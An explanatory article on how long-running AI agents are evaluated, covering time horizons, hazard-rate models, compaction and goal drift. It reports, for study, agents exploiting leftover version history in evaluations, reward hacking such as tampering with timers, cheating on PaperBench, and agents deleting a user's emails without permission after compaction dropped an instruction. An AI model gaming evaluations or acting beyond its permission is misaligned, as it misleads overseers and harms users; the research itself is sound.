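# How task length and mid-task goal changes affect the evaluation of long-running AI agents

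## How a long task differs from a single question

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It uses a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and continues until it submits its work or stops. People now give agents jobs that last hours or days, and they often change what they want partway through. Evaluators have had to adjust to long tasks and changing goals, because they developed many of their methods for simpler tests in which a model reads a question and answers it.

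MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects, is a familiar example of a single-question test. The model answers each question separately, and the evaluator checks each answer against a key. Such tests are repeatable and make models easy to compare, but, as *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) points out, a model can do well on them and still fail as an agent, for instance by omitting a necessary tool call.

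Now suppose the evaluator instead gives the agent a folder of code and asks it to fix the program inside, which adds up a shop's invoices but crashes on one of them. No answer key lists the correct reply. The agent has to find out what is wrong, which it can only do by taking actions.

### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the invoice program, the cycle goes roughly as follows. The software around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, combines the user's instruction with a list of available tools and sends this text to the model. The model can reply with a final message or a request to use a tool. Its first reply is a request to run the program. The scaffold runs it, adds the error message to the end of the text, and sends the longer text back. The model then requests the line that failed, and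 the scaffold adds that too. The model edits the program and runs it again, which may reveal a second error that the first had hidden and lead to another edit. When the program works, the model writes a closing message with no tool request, which ends the loop and, in an evaluation, serves as the submission.

*ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use many interdependent tools, has a compact formula for this:

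$$a_t = \mathrm{LLM}\left(I, \{(a_i, o_i)\}_{i=1}^{t-1}\right)$$

In a long task, the agent's action at step $t$ depends on the instruction $I$, every earlier action $a_i$, and the observation $o_i$ that followed each action. A question-answering test gives the agent only $I$.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, but every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call. When the history passes a certain size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there, a process called compaction. A detail left out of the shorter version can be lost for the rest of the task unless the agent comes across it again in the files.

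### What changes for the evaluator

An agent's actions change the environment it works in. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks, therefore defines a task as an instruction paired with a starting state. The evaluator has to build that state and restore it before every attempt, because anything left over from earlier attempts can spoil the test. Anthropic reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts.

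Grading a long task also means checking the state of the environment when the agent finishes. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

An early mistake in a long task can also affect every later step, whereas a wrong answer on an exam loses only the marks for that question. If the agent decides at step three that the invoice crashing the program is corrupt and deletes it, the crashes will stop, but every later check will run on the wrong data.

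An agent working on a long task can notice and repair its errors, so the task partly measures how well it does this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, sorted failed runs by cause. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures. The later OpenAI model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though half of its failures came from giving up too early. A single-answer test could not have detected this difference in repetition. The comparison is imperfect because o1 was failing at harder tasks, and both models are now old.

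A long task also usually has several right ways to finish. One agent might rewrite the function that reads the invoices, while another corrects a single character in it. Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because it found that checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls fail agents that take valid routes nobody foresaw. Even a check on the result can be too narrow. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the test marked it as a failure. But evaluators can't always ignore the path. If the user has forbidden the agent to touch the payment records, editing them is a violation even if the resulting program works.

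Repeated attempts at the same task can produce very different results. Answers to single questions also vary, but an agent's variations become part of its later input. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes runs that began to diverge within the first few percent of the text they generated, with each difference changing the context for what followed. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third.

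Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise in an agent's score but doesn't eliminate it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. Each configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its runs, and published improvements are often no bigger than that. The noise is worse with fewer tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers four tasks, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

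An evaluator has to decide what "can do the task" means. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is $0.75^3$, or about 42%, which matters more to a customer who needs the booking to work every time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%, which matters more to a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts.

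The score also depends on the scaffold, and the evidence on how much is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, tried the same model in Claude Code and in a very simple loop, and found no real difference on its own tasks. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resamples of METR's data. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's usual scaffold for that model in only 14.5% of resamples.

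These results can both be right. METR's measure has wide error bars, so it could easily miss a moderate effect, and its tasks don't allow the human check-ins that Claude Code and Codex normally get. The effect also seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. The estimate is 0.852 for one benchmark and 0.151 for another, though the second has a very wide margin of error. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best scaffold for Claude, GPT and two other model families changed from one benchmark to the next. It seems safest to treat any agent's score as belonging to the model and scaffold together, which is how Krsteski and colleagues define an agent.

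Evaluators also cap the number of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) an agent can use, and an agent that runs out fails even if it was close to finishing. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt. The model's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the result barely changed. Without such a check, it is hard to tell an agent that can't do the task from one that needed a larger budget.

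### What task length measures

Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task. Kwa and colleagues at METR give several examples. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster takes 8 hours. A single question is at the short end of this scale, where tasks take less than about a minute and test knowledge without requiring agency.

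An agent's running time is easy to confuse with the length of its task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and their speed varies widely with the computing provider and the setup. A night-long run is therefore weak evidence of how long the task was.

The number of steps is no better a guide to task length, because an agent may write a whole script in one step where a person would write and test it in pieces. Token counts are even worse, because they can vary widely between scaffolds even when the tasks, and so their lengths, are the same. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. One scaffold used 3.9 million input tokens and scored 57.8%, while the other used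 256.9 million, about 65 times as many, and scored 52.1%.

Human time also has a weakness, because it depends on who does the task. METR suggests thinking of someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, since a person who already knows the code would often need far less time. The advantage of human time is that it stays the same when the model or scaffold changes. METR uses it for its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent has a predicted 50% chance of success.

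METR's (2026) note on the limits of the time horizon describes it as a measure of serial human labour, so a large amount of work is not necessarily a long task. In METR's example, solving 1,000 separate mathematics problems that take an hour each is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people, or 1,000 copies of a model, could split the set and finish within the hour. Searching ten million words for one sentence can be divided just as easily. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system. Adding workers would not help much, because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

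### Sustaining work and revising it

For example, a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference. The flight must arrive before the opening session, the hotel must be within walking distance, and the total cost must be under €1,500. The agent buys a flight for €600 and starts comparing hotels. The user then writes that the budget is now €1,000.

Up to then the agent only had to keep working towards a fixed goal. It had to keep to the arrival time, walking distance and spending limit through dozens of searches, and perhaps through a compaction. If it had gone over €1,500, that would have been goal drift, a departure from a goal that nobody had changed.

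The new message also requires the agent to revise its work. It should drop the old limit, keep the other two conditions, and account for what it has already done. The flight is paid for, which leaves €400. If three nights near the venue cost €450, the agent has to exchange the flight, if the fare allows it, or ask the user which condition to relax. An agent that had known the €1,000 limit from the start might have bought a cheaper flight. In a question-answering test, the evaluator could change the number and ask again, but here the agent has to deal with the ticket it bought under the old limit.

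The loop does little to help. Codex, as Bolin describes it, adds a new user message to the end of the history and leaves the earlier messages in place. The model's input then contains both budgets and every search it made under the old one, and the model has to work out which parts still apply.

Success at sustained work is weak evidence that an agent can handle a change of goal, and vice versa. An agent that sticks to its first instruction could do very well while the goal stays fixed and badly once the user changes it. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that its suite had no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human, so the time horizons it had published by then concern only sustained work. Some newer benchmarks introduce changes deliberately. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models two versions of the same 24 tasks, one with the final information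 supplied from the start and one with it supplied as a correction partway through. Of the 360 pairs of attempts, 52 went from success to failure under the correction, and 20 went from failure to success. Each model attempted each version only once, so ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of the changes in both directions.

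## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the attempt. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the agent's chance of finishing is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At 99% per step, the agent has a 90% chance of getting through 10 steps but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. Its success rate reaches one half when $p^n = 0.5$, which gives

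$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This comes to about 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and about 693 for $p = 0.999$. The better agent can complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, but on a test of single steps it would lead by only 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. An agent whose accuracy on each step improves from 98% to 99% and then to 99.5% seems to be levelling off, but each improvement roughly doubles the length of task it can manage.

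Judging an agent at a single length is also risky. If it finishes 90% of 8-step tasks, the formula predicts 66% at 32 steps and 19% at 128. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models at several lengths and warns that reliability that seems high enough at 8 steps can be falling toward zero by 32.

The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, but real agents often do. If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of a fatal one at each step drops from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$. For an agent with 99% step accuracy, repairing half its mistakes raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 138. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 693, the same as for an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none.

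So step accuracy alone can't predict success on a long task. Whether an agent recovers from an error also depends on how it chooses its actions. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared agents that choose whichever next step looks best with agents that first look ahead to where each choice leads. The agents that looked ahead consistently recovered from early errors, while the others rarely did. The environments were fully predictable, though, which makes looking ahead much easier than in most real work.

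### A constant rate of failure

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured length in human time, as METR does. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human work, however much of the task it has already done. This risk is the hazard rate. If it equals $\lambda$ per minute, the chance of getting through $t$ minutes is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to one half at $h = \ln 2/\lambda$. Substituting for $\lambda$ gives

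$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. The agent has a half-life, much as a radioactive isotope does.

The horizon for any other success rate follows by solving for $t$:

$$t_{80} = h\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32h \qquad t_{99} = h\log_2\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.0145h$$

An agent with a 10-hour horizon could therefore do tasks of about 3 hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of under 9 minutes with 99% reliability. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day one.

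Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve METR uses, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

The model makes strong assumptions: the agent must complete every part of the task, its risk of failure per minute never changes, and all tasks of the same length are equally risky. Humans did not fit the model well even in Ord's first analysis. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant risk would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the data might mix people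 of different abilities.

A rival account treats a long task as a harder opponent instead of a longer chain of steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating task length like a rating in a contest. In a Bradley–Terry contest, each side's chance of winning is its own score divided by the sum of the two scores. Applied in the simplest way, with $h$ as the agent's score and $t$ as the task's, this gives

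$$P(t) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, almost exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

$$P(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

The parameter $s$ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on when $k < 1$, and rises when $k > 1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for humans. Less than two weeks later, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis.

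For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, the three curves give quite different predictions:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% success | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Longest task at 99% success | 8.7 min | 31 seconds | 6.1 min |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The existing data can't settle whether the Weibull or METR's logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and worse for seven others. But by Ord's calculation, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic curve. Anyone who needs that success rate should probably not rely on either estimate.

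### What repeated attempts add

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the curve Hamilton found, so Hamilton's result doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on every task, with a half-life of 10 hours on half of the tasks and 1 hour on the rest. Across all tasks, its chance of failing is 28% in the first hour but only 7% in the tenth, given success up to then. The chance falls because the runs that last that long are almost all on the easier tasks, not because any task becomes safer as the agent works on it.

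Evaluators learn more by giving the agent the same task several times. They call the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed pass^k. Over a benchmark, both depend on how the successes are spread among the tasks. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task and its attempts are independent, pass@4 is 94% and pass^4 is 6%. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both are 50%.

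Pass^k can also be used to check whether the hazard is constant. If it is, four attempts at a one-hour task carry as much risk as one four-hour task, so the agent should be as likely to succeed in all four attempts as to finish the four-hour task. The 50% horizon for four straight successes should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

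In METR's data, the horizon for four straight successes is longer than a constant hazard predicts. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría which found that the single-run horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-run horizon, while a constant hazard predicts 4 times. An agent with a 10-hour single-run horizon would therefore have a four-run horizon of a little over 4 hours, rather than 2.5 hours. Agents were better at repeating a short task than at finishing a long one with the same total amount of work. If a Weibull curve describes each task, this corresponds to $k$ of about 1.6, which means that the hazard rises during the task.

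Zhao's own estimates are more mixed. None clearly showed a falling hazard. In METR's older data, the hazard clearly rose for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, it clearly rose for three out of five models when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, and for none out of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

Even a clear result could arise either because the risk of failure rises as the agent works or because long tasks are harder from the start. To tell which, an evaluator has to compare the same early steps in a short task and a long one. Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists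 of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain than on a 48-step chain.

These models were small and not acting as agents, so the effect may be a different size in agents. But the experiment shows that lengthening a task can make its early steps harder, which neither $p^n$ nor Ord's model accounts for.

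### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues looked at another possible cause, the model's own mistakes. To test only whether a model could carry out a plan, they supplied the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous total was already wrong.

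Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so assuming a constant $p$ would have overestimated success.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that length alone did some harm. It fell further as they planted more errors. Length alone barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way,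 and after a series of wrong answers another wrong answer is more likely.

Reasoning seemed to prevent self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did equally well at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Most agents now use models that reason, so self-conditioning might no longer seem to be a problem.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models an incorrect draft and looked at the cases where they recognised that it was wrong. On the number puzzle Game of 24, Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B, also a reasoning model, still did much worse than without one. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answering multiple-choice questions often repeated wrong answers that the researchers had put in the conversation, and did so more often as the number of wrong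 answers grew.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found evidence that longer prompts do not explain this effect in small code-writing models. Showing a model its own failed program lowered its score by 6.1 percentage points, while showing it a similar amount of correct code from other tasks did not. The harm was clear in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but absent at 7 billion. Together, these results suggest that self-conditioning depends heavily on the model. They are weak evidence about the strongest current agents, since most tests used small or open models and short exchanges.

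Removing mistakes from an agent's history can help when the task is only a conversation, and Sinha and colleagues found that clearing the history helped models that don't reason. But an agent's mistakes also change its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varied the record of an error separately from its lasting effect, and found that removing the record hurts when the effect remains. If the agent from the invoice example deletes an invoice and the scaffold then erases the record of the deletion, the invoice is still missing, and the agent no longer has any reason to restore it.

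Errors that persist in the work may matter more in practice than self-conditioning. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, sorted failed turns by cause. Problems specific to long sessions accounted for 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi-K2.6. In the largest group of these failures, the model did the current step correctly but started from a wrong earlier result.

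### Instructions lost in compaction

An agent can also fail on a long task because it has lost some of its instructions. Scaffolds usually compact the history when it fills 90 to 95% of the context window, most often by having the model summarise its work so far.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, ran into this problem with an agent called OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue had used prompts such as "Check with me" when testing the agent. It worked on a small test inbox but began deleting emails from Yue's real one. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost the original instruction.

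Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so losing it was a large part of the problem but probably not all of it.

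In a wider test, Wang and colleagues added similar instructions to long conversations and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. When they had a separate program extract such instructions and attach them to the summary, over 90% survived.

The 17% figure probably overstates the risk for the best agents, because most of the models writing the summaries were fairly small and many of the conversations were stitched together from unrelated material. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

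Salle and colleagues think summaries lose rules because they mostly cover what the agent needs to continue. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but a rule such as "don't touch the payment records" may exist only in the conversation. Once a summary omits that rule, later summaries have no source to restore it from. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lacked about one rule and the tenth lacked about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

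An evaluator who looked only at scores could miss these problems. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain it.

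### Goal drift

An agent may also move away from its goal while the instruction is still in its context. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told an agent in a simulated investment firm either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profit. The agent then received emails and news articles favouring the opposite goal, none of which directly told it to change.

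The researchers divided the available stocks into those that suited the assigned goal and those that suited the competing one. They measured drift as the drop in the share of money the agent put into suitable stocks when it was under pressure. If that share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. A second score measured the agent's failure to sell unsuitable stocks it already held.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximise profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal, greatly reduced drift.

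A forceful prompt was less effective when the agent had to change its behaviour. In another version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the original goal almost perfectly even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. Models generally did worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones.

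To test whether distance from the instruction alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as in self-conditioning, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

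Newer models coped better with pressure alone. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their measure uses the agent's current holdings, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

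Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A score of 1 means all the money is in the wrong stocks. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero through 30 rounds of pressure.

The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten rounds. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money to meet it, but kept the stocks they already held.

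Some of this may have been confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini did much better once the prompt stated that the goal applied to existing holdings as well as new money. How much drift was inherited also differed between the trading simulation and a second one set in a hospital emergency room.

Coding agents face similar pressures from the code and comments they read. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave agents a series of programming tasks and a constraint to follow throughout. Agents broke some constraints much more readily than others. The study identifies three likely factors: how well the constraint agreed with the values the model learned in training, how much pressure the agent faced to break it, and how much context had built up.

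## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

Every curve in the previous section depends on $h$, the 50% time horizon. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, running an agent on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues describe the original version, from March 2025. METR revised the set of tasks in January and November 2026.

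### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These 97 take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each.

METR wrote the other 66 tasks itself so that it could measure older models. Each is a single step that takes between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute, so with HCAST and RE-Bench alone, METR could have concluded only that GPT-3's horizon was very short.

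Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR groups similar tasks into families, such as crosswords of different sizes, because an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, expanded the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

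### Timing skilled people

METR timed professionals on the HCAST tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and worked in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and the professionals earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. For the shortest tasks, METR staff used a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they answered.

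The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times:

$$t = (t_1 \times t_2 \times \dots \times t_n)^{1/n}$$

If two people finish a task in 1 hour and a third takes 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes. One very slow person therefore has less influence on the geometric mean. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, which probably makes some tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who failed might have needed much longer.

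The goal in RE-Bench tasks is to get the best possible score, and there is no natural finishing point, so METR sets their length at 8 hours. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours.

When a task has no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an estimate, which may draw on its staff's trial runs or on the times for similar tasks. In the original suite, 21 tasks had estimated lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of tasks in the later 228-task suite had estimated lengths, and that people typically made about four attempts per task. Estimates are much more common for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest agents. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

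### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that doesn't respond properly. It then runs the agent six times on each test task, with a limit on tokens and time. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task.

An agent can raise its measured score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the software running the tests breaks and some tasks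 need repairs.

METR counts each run as either a success or a failure, even when the scoring program gives partial credit. For tasks with a range of possible scores, it sets the pass mark at a human level. An agent that gets most of the way to the human score on a RE-Bench problem therefore counts the same as one that submits nothing. This keeps the measure simple, but the horizon can fail to reflect real progress on the hardest tasks.

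### Fitting the curve

METR now has a length for each task and a set of successes and failures for the agent. It fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$. The parameter $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when $t = h$. The parameter $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $b = 1$, the formula becomes $h/(h+t)$, the Bradley–Terry curve from the previous section.

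The meaning of $b$ is easier to see in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{P(t)}{1 - P(t)} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^b$$

Each doubling of task length divides the odds by $2^b$, so the odds halve if $b$ is 1 and fall to a quarter if $b$ is 2.

Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six runs on a 15-minute task, three of six on a 2-hour task and one of six on a 16-hour task. Its horizon is 2 hours, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. At 15 minutes, one-eighth of the horizon, its odds of success are 5 to 1, so $8^b = 5$ and $b \approx 0.77$. The same value of $b$ gives odds of 1 to 5 at 16 hours, so the curve passes through all three results.

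Real results never line up this neatly. The fit therefore looks for the values of $h$ and $b$ that make the observed results most likely. If an agent succeeds in $s_i$ of $n_i$ runs on task $i$, this means choosing $h$ and $b$ to maximise

$$\prod_i P(t_i)^{s_i}\,\bigl(1-P(t_i)\bigr)^{n_i-s_i}$$

To keep large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of four gets a weight of one half, so the family counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

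To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of task families, tasks and runs from its data. The resulting confidence intervals are wide. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

GPT-5 is a useful example because METR has published more detail about its results than a single number, though the model came out in August 2025 and its horizon is now far behind the best. METR's estimates at release were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

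These two numbers are enough to recover $b$. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so

$$\left(\frac{h}{t_{80}}\right)^b = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/25)} \approx 0.81$$

Ord's constant-hazard model would put the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes. METR's figure is little more than half of that. The two curves also disagree about long tasks:

| Task length | Logistic, $b = 0.81$ | Constant hazard |
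|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

So GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict, and more reliable on long ones. The value of $b$ varies by model, and the published horizons give about 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.9 for OpenAI's o3. These differences may not mean much, though, because Nguyen and Fithian found that one shared slope for all models generally predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each.

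### Tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty

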